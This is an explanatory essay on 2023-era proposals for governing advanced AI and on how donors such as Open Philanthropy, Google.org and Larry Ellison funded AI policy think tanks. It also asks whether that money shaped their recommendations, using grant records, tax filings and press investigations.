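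Testing a frontier model costs far less than training one, so Blair and Hague were too pessimistic about testing when they warned that a laboratory too small to matter globally would be worse than none. With much less than £1 billion a year, the institute hired researchers from leading laboratories and in 2024 tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But Blair and Hague were right to worry about its authority. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, still has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, and Britain has not created the regulator that Sentinel was supposed to advise.

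They also wanted more public computing power. Britain planned to buy 3,000 specialised AI chips for researchers, which they said was a tenth of the number OpenAI had used to train one model. They asked for 30,000, with stricter conditions for users who wanted the most computing power. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 chips.

### A scientific panel

No national laboratory can control models that companies abroad develop and release over the internet. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) sorted the proposals for global bodies by function and compared them with existing organisations. Three of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was an OpenAI contractor. Most of the others came from universities.

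The least controversial proposal was a panel to establish what scientists agree on, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The comparison is useful because governments that disagree about policy can still accept a shared account of the facts, and the IPCC summarises evidence without telling governments what to do. The comparison is weaker on the evidence itself, because the IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin and experts disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction. Ho and colleagues worried that governments would nominate members who suited them, with no mature science to limit the politics. They also thought the technology might change faster than a large panel could write about it.

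That October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a more detailed plan for such a panel. Its seven authors included Schmidt, Jason Matheny of RAND and the heads of two AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The panel would deal only with safety and security, have no power over policy, and report regularly on what AI could do and when it might reach certain milestones. It would be independent of commercial bias and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would share detailed information.

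Those last two aims conflict. Climate scientists can take their own measurements, but much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that train them. A panel that needs the companies' cooperation may find it hard to publish something they dislike. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* opposed creating a panel at all and called the IPCC's own reports "supposedly authoritative".

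Two bodies now do this work. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose members the General Assembly appointed the same month over American opposition. The panel covers all non-military AI, a much wider subject than Suleyman and colleagues had wanted.

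### An inspectorate

Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to lead to something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues set out a range of options. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organisation could check whether each country had adopted good rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for airlines. The most intrusive option, and the closest to what the IAEA does, was to inspect large data centres.

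The nuclear comparison is useful because training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes equipment that is expensive and hard to hide, and only a few countries make the best chips. To make countries take part, governments could refuse imports of AI from those outside the system, just as they can refuse flights from countries with poor safety oversight.

Training an AI model gets cheaper every year, whereas enriching uranium does not get easier. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Inspectors of large data centres could find the first company to build a dangerous model, but would probably miss later companies that could build one with less computing power. A finished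 model can also be copied, which uranium cannot. Countries might fear that inspectors would steal their secrets or that rivals would cheat. Governments never agreed on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention.

An inspectorate still seems useful for gaining time, if governments set it up early. They have not set one up, and no international body can inspect a company's data centre or stop a training run.

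### A joint laboratory, and access for poorer countries

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share equipment that none of them would pay for alone. Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project along the same lines, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Blair and Hague also loosely compared Sentinel to CERN.

The comparison with CERN works well for cost but poorly for secrecy. CERN can publish its results because new particles have no obvious military use and companies are not trying to sell them. An AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous findings secret. It would also need models that belong to private companies, and Ho and colleagues feared that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good. Governments have not built such a laboratory, but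 several countries have instead linked their national testing institutes in a network, which began work in November 2024.

Ho and colleagues also considered an organisation to bring advanced AI to countries that could not afford to develop it, as the international partnership Gavi does with vaccines. No such organisation exists either. Access might persuade governments to accept safety rules, but a general-purpose model useful enough to share may also be dangerous if misused, and many people would first need electricity, internet connections and training.

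### Racing a rival while cooperating with it

Many of those who wanted to stay ahead of China also wanted to reach agreements with it. Shanahan warned senators that each country was convinced the other was rapidly building military AI, and that both might rush untested systems into service. He recommended that the two countries hold talks that included military experts with practical experience, but also said that the United States could not risk slowing down.

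The usual proposal was to cooperate on a few dangers and compete on everything else. Schmidt called for "selective decoupling and continued collaboration" in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. At the forum, he thought governments were unlikely to restrict robotic warfare but might agree to keep it under meaningful human control. Blair and Hague proposed a loose, unenforced agreement on principles with every country, including China, and a stricter promise from the nuclear powers to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

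This answer works best where an accident would hurt both sides and neither has to give up an advantage. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

It works less well for an inspectorate, because the chip controls and the inspections require different things from China. Ho and colleagues suggested offering access to computing power as a reward for accepting international rules. But the United States was already withholding its best chips from China to keep it behind, and had not offered to lift the controls in return for inspections. If the controls push China to build a complete chip industry of its own, they will also make the supply chain less concentrated and inspections less practical. Supporters of the controls could reply that a lead gives the United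 States time to make its own systems safe, but that depends on American companies using the time for safety rather than just racing one another.

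## Who paid for the work

Supporters of all four kinds of proposal relied on donors. Much of the money came from technology companies or people who grew rich building them. Matsakis reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy alone had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Its spending on AI went beyond policy research and included $30 million given to OpenAI in 2017, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Google, Eric Schmidt and Larry Ellison funded think tanks with quite different priorities. RAND earned most of its income from the US government.

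### Where the figures come from

No single document shows who paid for a think tank, so a reader has to combine several.

The funder's grant page is usually the most informative source because it gives the recipient, sum, date and purpose, but the funder can revise it later. An early version of Open Philanthropy's page *Center for a New American Security Work on AI Governance* listed a three-year grant to CNAS of $4,816,710. A later version lists $5,149,398, with a note that the amount changed in April 2024, so two articles that quote different sums for this grant could both be accurate.

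American charities also file a tax return, Form 990. RAND's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to September 2023 shows revenue of $467.2 million and 2,296 employees. The public copy generally omits donors' names, but a private foundation has to list its grants in its own return, so a reader can often find a gift there. Commercial databases collect the foundations' returns and sort the grants by recipient, as in Cause IQ's *RAND Corporation (RAND)*.

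Those databases list Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND under Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy chose the grants, and Good Ventures paid for many of them. Both organisations described the grants on their websites, so adding the two lists together counts the same money twice.

Some think tanks also publish audited accounts and a yearly list of donors. The accounts show how much money came with conditions, and their figures can differ from those in the tax return. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* put its revenue for the same year at $501.7 million, which differs from the tax return figure because it includes $20 million in unrealised investment gains and the income of subsidiaries in Britain and Australia.

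### RAND's three gifts in 2023

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny used it to start a research fund and a training programme in technology policy. Politico reported a further $10 million in May for biosecurity, the prevention of natural and man-made epidemics. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a grant of $10.5 million in October.

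The May and October gifts were separate, though similar in size, since Cause IQ lists both alongside the $5.5 million. Another database, Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, dates all three to 2023. Together they total $26 million.

Later versions of the Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures websites list a fourth figure, $14 million for a biosecurity gift to RAND. This is probably the May gift, increased by $4 million. If it were a separate gift, the total would be $40 million, more than the $39.3 million that Grantable finds from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024 combined.

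Only part of the $26 million paid for work on AI. The May gift was for biosecurity, and Matheny divided the October gift among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2.5 million for the training programme and research fund, and $6 million for the *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*.

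### CSET and the smaller recipients

Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million over five years in January 2019 to help create CSET, according to its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures lists another $8 million in January 2021. For the third grant, in August 2021, CSET announced an increase of $42 million, while Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records $38.92 million over three years. The funder's three figures add up to $101.9 million, which fits CSET's statement that its total had passed $100 million. Politico mentioned only the $55 million and the $42 million, which come to $97 million.

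Open Philanthropy funded some policy researchers indirectly. In 2022 it gave $2.7 million for AI governance work to Rethink Priorities, which funded IAPS. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* lists a smaller grant to Rethink Priorities in April 2023 for research on security features in hardware. Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, and gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million late that year.

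### Google's fund

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, entered the field on a large scale in September 2023. Gosselink (2023), in *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*, announced a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities that would study AI's effects on security, jobs and the economy, and ways of governing it. The first ten recipients were:

- the Aspen Institute
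- the Brookings Institution
- the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- CNAS
- CSIS
- the Institute for Security and Technology
- the Leadership Conference Education Fund
- MIT Work of the Future
- the R Street Institute
- SeedAI.

These organisations had no common position on regulation. R Street's Adam Thierer opposed the licences that Paul Scharre of CNAS came to support, and the Leadership Conference Education Fund belongs to a civil rights coalition. Axios' *Google pledges $20 million for responsible AI fund* named the other nine organisations but left out the civil rights group, which made the list look narrower than it was.

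Gosselink presented the variety as the fund's purpose. Variety would also suit a company that wanted good relations with every side, and the list of names doesn't show which motive mattered more. Google did not announce how much each organisation would receive. An equal split among the ten would give each $2 million, but the fund was also meant for institutions in other countries.

In April 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced another $15 million, bringing the total to more than $35 million. CSIS is also in the new group of recipients, along with the conservative think tank American Compass, the Urban Institute and Chile's national AI centre.

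### Founders, companies and foundations

Several think tanks depended on one rich founder or patron, as SCSP did on Eric Schmidt. Larry Ellison's foundation gave the Tony Blair Institute about $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and promised more than $200 million after that, according to a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. On those figures, Ellison's gifts in three years were larger than everything Open Philanthropy had awarded CSET by 2021. But the Tony Blair Institute works on many subjects and advises governments, so only a small part of his money can have paid for its report on AI.

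ITIF took money from many companies. It has published their names, which include Google and Microsoft, but not how much each one gave.

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute and gave it £5 million for its first five years. The foundation's money originally came from the carmaker William Morris, so the foundation had a less obvious stake in AI policy than a technology company would.

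On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest. The joint pledge covered many kinds of work, and much of the money was never intended for think tanks. In Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023), a senior vice president at one of the ten foundations argued that they could check private interests and pay for independent testing and audits, so that the leading companies would not be the only experts on their own products. The work she praised included a Data & Society project on assessing algorithms and research by the Institute for Security and Technology, which was also on Google's list.

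The foundations promised $200 million for a different set of concerns from those Open Philanthropy's grants supported. Comparing that planned sum with Open Philanthropy's $330 million would be misleading, because Open Philanthropy had already spent its money.

Foundations have continued to enter the field. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) said it aimed to give $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, after $10 million in exploratory grants earlier in the year. It was already funding AI research at CSET in 2023.

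The main sums for the work of 2023, with the earlier grants that supported it, were:

| Recipient | Funder | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $10 million, apparently raised later to $14 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $10.5 million | October 2023 | Training, research fund, graduate school and China centre |
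| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | January 2019 | Founding grant, over five years |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | January 2021 | General support |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $38.9 million ($42 million according to CSET) | August 2021 | General support |
| CSET | Hewlett Foundation | $5 million | Over five years, for a project launched in 2020 | AI and cybersecurity |
| CNAS | Open Philanthropy | $5.1 million | Over three years; sum revised April 2024 | AI policy and governance |
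| Horizon | Open Philanthropy | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | First group of fellows |
| Rethink Priorities | Open Philanthropy | $2.7 million | 2022 | AI governance research |
| Rethink Priorities | Open Philanthropy | About $155,000 | April 2023 | AI governance, mainly hardware security |
| Ten first grantees and others | Google.org | $20 million in total | September 2023 | Research and debate on AI policy |
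| Tony Blair Institute | Larry Ellison's foundation | About $130 million | 2021–2023 | The institute's work in general |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Nuffield Foundation | £5 million | From 2018, over five years | Founding the institute |
| Various | Ten American foundations | More than $200 million promised | November 2023 | AI in the public interest |

### Gifts with and without conditions

A restricted gift comes with a purpose or time limit that the recipient must respect. For example, Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $116,744 for Scharre's work on AI and security, so CNAS could not have spent it on other research. The recipient decides how to use an unrestricted gift. Think tanks usually prefer unrestricted money because it can pay for rent, work that no donor has asked for, or a quick response to a new bill.

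CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, argued in 2021 that general support let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term products for a client. Restricted grants are easier for outsiders to check, though. Anyone can compare Scharre's publications with the grant that paid for them, whereas general support is spread across everything an organisation does.

The three gifts to RAND fell somewhere between general funding and funding for a specific topic. Good Ventures reported them all in its tax filings as "General Support", and Matheny decided how to use them. But Open Philanthropy counted two of them as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It gave the April money partly because it admired Matheny's work elsewhere, including at CSET, which it had funded, so it may have known his priorities well enough not to need to specify a topic.

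### Three per cent of RAND, most of CSET

The importance of a gift depends on the recipient's income, since $10 million makes little difference to one think tank but funds another for most of a year. RAND and CSET are useful to compare because they received similar amounts from Open Philanthropy.

RAND's financial year ends on 30 September, so the October gift falls in the following year. The April and May gifts total $15.5 million, about 3 per cent of RAND's $501.7 million revenue. Using the smaller revenue figure from the tax return, or counting the May gift as $14 million, changes that share by less than one percentage point.

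CSET is part of Georgetown University and does not file its own tax return, so Open Philanthropy's share of its funding has to be estimated by adding up grants. CSET reported $5 million over five years from the Hewlett Foundation for its work on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy's $101.9 million is about 95 per cent of the two funders' combined $106.9 million. Its share of all CSET's funding was a little lower, because Georgetown and a network of universities also supported CSET. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely", while CSET's spokesperson called it the largest donor.

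CNAS falls between them, if its grant is spread evenly over three years and compared with the revenue that InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* gives from its 2024 filing:

| | RAND | CNAS | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy money in a year | $15.5 million | $1.7 million | $14.6 million (average, 2019–2025) |
| Income in a year | $501.7 million | $14.1 million | At least $15.3 million |
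| Open Philanthropy's share | 3% | 12% | Up to 95% |

Without Open Philanthropy's grants, CSET would have had to find a new funder or close. RAND as a whole would have been little affected, because it depended far more on the government it advised. Federal agencies supplied 88 per cent of RAND's revenue from American contracts and grants in 2023.

The 3 per cent figure understates how much the gifts mattered to RAND's work on AI policy, because most of RAND's income is for contract work on subjects such as defence and health. Open Philanthropy's share of RAND's spending on AI policy would be a better measure, but RAND's accounts list all research as a single expense of $328.9 million.

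Contributions to RAND rose from $14.8 million in 2022 to $74.6 million in 2023, and the part without donor restrictions rose from $0.4 million to $32.4 million. If RAND booked both of Open Philanthropy's gifts as unrestricted, they made up nearly half of that $32.4 million. This is a rough estimate, because RAND also counts a restricted gift as unrestricted if it meets the donor's conditions within the year. Even so, Open Philanthropy may have supplied a large part of what Matheny could spend on new subjects, although its gifts were only 3 per cent of RAND's revenue.

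### What disclosure leaves out

RAND discloses more than many think tanks, but its donor list still has large gaps. *How We're Funded*, which RAND updated in October 2026, divides RAND's revenue of $469.7 million by type of source and names donors who gave at least $100,000. It omits smaller donors and gives no amounts for the named ones, so readers can't tell a $100,000 donor from a $10 million donor.

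Some of the names on RAND's list are intermediaries. Many rich Americans give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally owns the money and passes it on when the donor recommends a recipient. RAND lists one unrestricted gift as coming from the National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", which identifies the source of the money. It lists the same trust again among gifts for particular purposes, but without naming an adviser. It also lists Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, which run donor-advised funds too, without saying whose money they passed on.

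Grants that pass through a second organisation are hard to trace for a similar reason. Open Philanthropy's records show its grants to Rethink Priorities, but not that Rethink Priorities was funding IAPS. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of the organisation's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon has since attracted other support. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends it to donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

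American law does not require think tanks to publicly disclose their private donors. AIPI did not name its first donors, so outsiders could not check whether those donors had invested in companies that its proposals would affect.

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, launched a searchable Think Tank Funding Tracker in January 2025. It covers 50 leading foreign-policy think tanks and counts money from foreign governments, the US government and large Pentagon contractors. More than a third of the 50 disclosed no donors when it launched. The tracker is useful for studying RAND, which received most of the federal money it found. It is much less useful for studying the AI debate of 2023, because it does not count money from private foundations, individual donors or technology companies that aren't large Pentagon contractors. For example, it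 includes CNAS's money from weapons makers but omits Open Philanthropy's grant to CNAS for AI governance and CNAS's share of Google's fund.

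## Did funders shape what the think tanks recommended?

Grant records show who paid for a think tank's work but not whether the money changed its advice. On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon argued that Open Philanthropy's money had reached Congress, federal agencies and the think tanks that advised them, and that it was pushing them all to focus on long-term risks. Critics have since repeated both his facts and his inferences, but the facts are much better supported.

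### What Politico documented

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains technology specialists and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy started the programme in 2022 and by October 2023 was paying for more than a dozen fellows working on AI. Chuck Schumer's three partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed AI licensing, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

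In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described how its placements worked. Fellows took about ten weeks of part-time training and then talked to offices that might host them. If a fellow and an office chose each other, Horizon paid for a year or two of full-time work, usually at $105,000 a year. Zwetsloot had helped launch CSET and worked for a few months as an OpenAI contractor.

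Bordelon also found personal and financial links between Open Philanthropy and two leading AI companies, besides the $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017:

- Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in 2016 in Asana, a software company that Dustin Moskovitz had co-founded and was then running. Asana and OpenAI later shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
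- Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy and then directed its AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was his former roommate.
- Jason Matheny, RAND's president, became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023.

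Open Philanthropy did not deny these links but disputed what they meant. Politico could not show that any fellow wrote a provision because Open Philanthropy wanted it, though the fellows had the opportunity. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its website that they would help to draft legislation, and photographs showed at least two fellows inside the first AI Insight Forum. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said that its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI.

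Four days later, a Fortune newsletter was much less cautious. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were directly influencing policy. The word "covertly" is hard to defend, because Horizon listed its fellows on its own website, where Bordelon found several of the details he used. But someone meeting a Senate aide might still not have known who paid the aide's salary.

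### The ethics objections and the replies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, including by drafting bills or briefing lawmakers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a friendly foundation to supply foreign-policy staff.

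Stretton's objection does not depend on proof that a bill was changed. Conflict-of-interest rules exist partly because outsiders can rarely prove that a conflict changed a decision. However, he went beyond the evidence when he described the fellows as staff the AI industry had inserted into Congress. Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker whose main donor owned part of an AI company, and as far as Politico reported, most of the fellows had not come from AI companies.

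Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the grant-maker had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Both men pointed out that other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

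The denial that applicants were screened was probably true of Horizon in 2023 but is less certain for the programme's first year. Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said there that it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship no longer included the passage about sharing that interest.

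The think tanks defended their independence. RAND's spokesman said that strict guidelines stopped funders from influencing its findings, and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" of Anthropic. CSET said that it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. CNAS said that it took no institutional positions and accepted money only for purposes that suited its mission. Levine denied that anyone in the network was acting for financial gain, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

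### Three ways money can matter

These replies address different accusations. Suppose a donor worried about engineered pandemics gives a think tank $1 million, and a year later the think tank publishes a report calling for controls on open models. The donor may have read a draft and asked the think tank to cut a paragraph about the benefits of openness. The donor may have chosen an author who had argued for controls for years. Or the author may have had no opinion and reached an honest conclusion, but would have studied hiring software if nobody had funded work on pandemics.

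A reader sees the same report in all three cases. Telling them apart takes other evidence:

| What the funder did | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a conclusion | Drafts that changed after the funder saw them, a contract that let it approve the text, or a researcher who lost a job over a finding | Published findings that weakened the funder's case |
| Picked people who already agreed | Authors who held the same view before the grant, and rejected applicants who did not | Grantees who disagreed with the funder before it chose them |
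| Decided which questions got studied | A shift in the think tank's topics after the grant, with varied answers | The same mix of topics before and after |

RAND's guidelines deal only with funders changing a researcher's conclusions. A researcher can be completely free to write what she thinks and still have her job because a donor liked her views.

For RAND's licensing proposal, the dates suggest that Open Philanthropy picked people who already agreed. Jeff Alstott circulated his detailed plan on 19 April 2023, the same month Open Philanthropy made its $5.5 million gift, so the gift can hardly have paid for much of the thinking behind the plan. Open Philanthropy also knew Matheny's priorities from his years at CSET. Paul Scharre of CNAS published a book about the dangers of autonomous weapons in 2018, received a grant in 2020 and later supported licensing.

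Philanthropies, including civil rights foundations, normally fund people sympathetic to their views. But an official who hears the same advice from RAND, CNAS, CSET and a Senate fellow may mistake it for four independent opinions. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained to Politico that the network was ideologically uniform and therefore much better coordinated than its critics. Levine replied that many grantees did not share Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophe. Comparing grantees' writing from before their grants with that of similar researchers without grants would test his claim, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

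### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

RAND's research on chatbots and biological weapons is a better test of funders' influence than most, because a donor worried about catastrophe would obviously have preferred one result. In an interim report in October 2023, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest described their method and some worrying answers from chatbots. They did not yet know whether those answers would help an attacker who already had internet access.

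The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came out in January 2024. It compared 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers in four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, the second had the internet and a chatbot called "LLM A", and the third had the internet and another chatbot, "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for up to 80 hours.

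Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed them and scored them again. The main measure, "viability", was the geometric mean of the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This stops a good score on one side from making up for a bad one on the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives √(1.25 × 4.50), or about 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

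| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot groups together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. It was above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experiment detected no effect. None of the plans was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the capabilities of the chatbots of summer 2023.

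The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The published scores imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so chatbots could have improved a plan by roughly 0.8 points. Differences between teams probably mattered more than the chatbots. An additional team of people skilled at getting round a chatbot's safeguards scored highest, at 5.24, but it relied mainly on published research. It beat the next best plan by only 0.13 points, and its plan did not go through the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

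RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) presented the study to readers of its newsletter. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the result, since the teams only wrote plans. If he is right, RAND erred toward reassurance, the opposite of what critics of its funding would expect.

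Mouton and colleagues thanked Matheny for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risk, and Alstott for overseeing the group of projects that included theirs. The money came from "gifts from RAND supporters" and RAND's own income. The researchers did not name the donors, so outsiders cannot confirm that Open Philanthropy's gifts paid for the study, though those gifts were available for this kind of work. If they did pay for it, they probably influenced the choice of question but not the finding. Matheny had told the Senate in April 2023 that new biological weapons were among his greatest worries about AI, and his own staff then published a finding that made the worry look less immediate.

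One result that is inconvenient for a donor does not rule out donor pressure on other work. The paper also advised governments to keep watching later models. That advice would suit a donor worried about AI risks, but the limits of the experiment were reason enough to give it.

### "Propaganda or Science"

In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, made a harsher accusation on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about advanced AI. *Propaganda or Science* examines every citation about biological weapons that 1a3orn could find in the paper on open models by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues. For 1a3orn, good evidence should show both that a model gives people information they could not easily find elsewhere and that lack of information is a large part of what stops them from making a weapon.

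1a3orn judged that none of the citations met both conditions. The best were statements from Anthropic, based on tests whose data the company had not published. Most of the others traced back to one exercise from June 2023, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine. 1a3orn wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same result regardless of the truth.

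The criticism of the evidence was largely right. Researchers who had written another paper of this kind accepted that, without a comparison to search engines, they could not show that the open models of the time made an attack more likely. But Seger and colleagues were mainly writing about future models, and had said explicitly that they were not claiming existing ones were already too risky. 1a3orn later admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but maintained that Seger's paper blurred it.

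The accusation about money has weaker support. Open Philanthropy also funded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a researcher had argued in a paper that producing a biological weapon is much harder than learning how to. 1a3orn relied on that paper, which undermines the claim that the funder's money always led to the same conclusion. An employee of another funded organisation replied that Open Philanthropy had almost never asked it to work on anything specific. Researchers who already feared this danger, and read and cited one another, could have produced a one-sided literature without any instructions. That literature would still mislead a legislator who assumed that its many citations reflected many experiments.

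RAND's internet-only teams provided the comparison that 1a3orn had found missing. So the same network of researchers and donors that had circulated the weak evidence may also have helped correct it.

### A paper that Sam Altman disliked

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper is about "costly signals", which CSET's summary explains as promises that people would lose money, reputation or political support by breaking. Toner was CSET's director of strategy and sat on OpenAI's board. She and her co-authors contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot, Claude, and treated the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to give something up for safety.

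Altman reportedly told Toner that the paper could damage OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to Axios (2023), the paper was one source of tension between Altman and the board. On 17 November the board, including Toner, dismissed him. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat.

CSET got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which came out better in the paper than OpenAI. But Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, and one of the paper's authors helped govern the company. Critics could have traced praise for either company to money, so the funding is weak evidence that funders shaped the paper's conclusions.

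The only documented pressure came after publication, from the head of a company that was not CSET's main funder. Toner's career at CSET did not suffer, since 80,000 Hours later introduced her as its interim executive director. CSET was evidently willing to annoy a powerful company, but the Toner case does not show whether it would have published something equally unwelcome to Open Philanthropy.

### Company money

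The clearest example of possible donor pressure on a technology think tank dates from 2017 and involves Google. In June that year Barry Lynn, who ran a team studying monopolies at New America, publicly praised the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of its parent company, had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. The New York Times reported that Schmidt expressed his displeasure to New America's head, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who soon afterwards told Lynn that his team would have to leave. Slaughter and Google both denied that Google had any role, and Slaughter said that Lynn had failed to cooperate with colleagues.

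This comes much closer than anything in the Politico investigation to showing that a researcher was punished for his conclusions, because a donor reportedly complained and the researcher then lost his position. It still isn't proof, because Slaughter gave another reason. Either way, researchers who see a colleague leave after criticising a donor may choose safer subjects, and that choice would not show up in any draft or contract.

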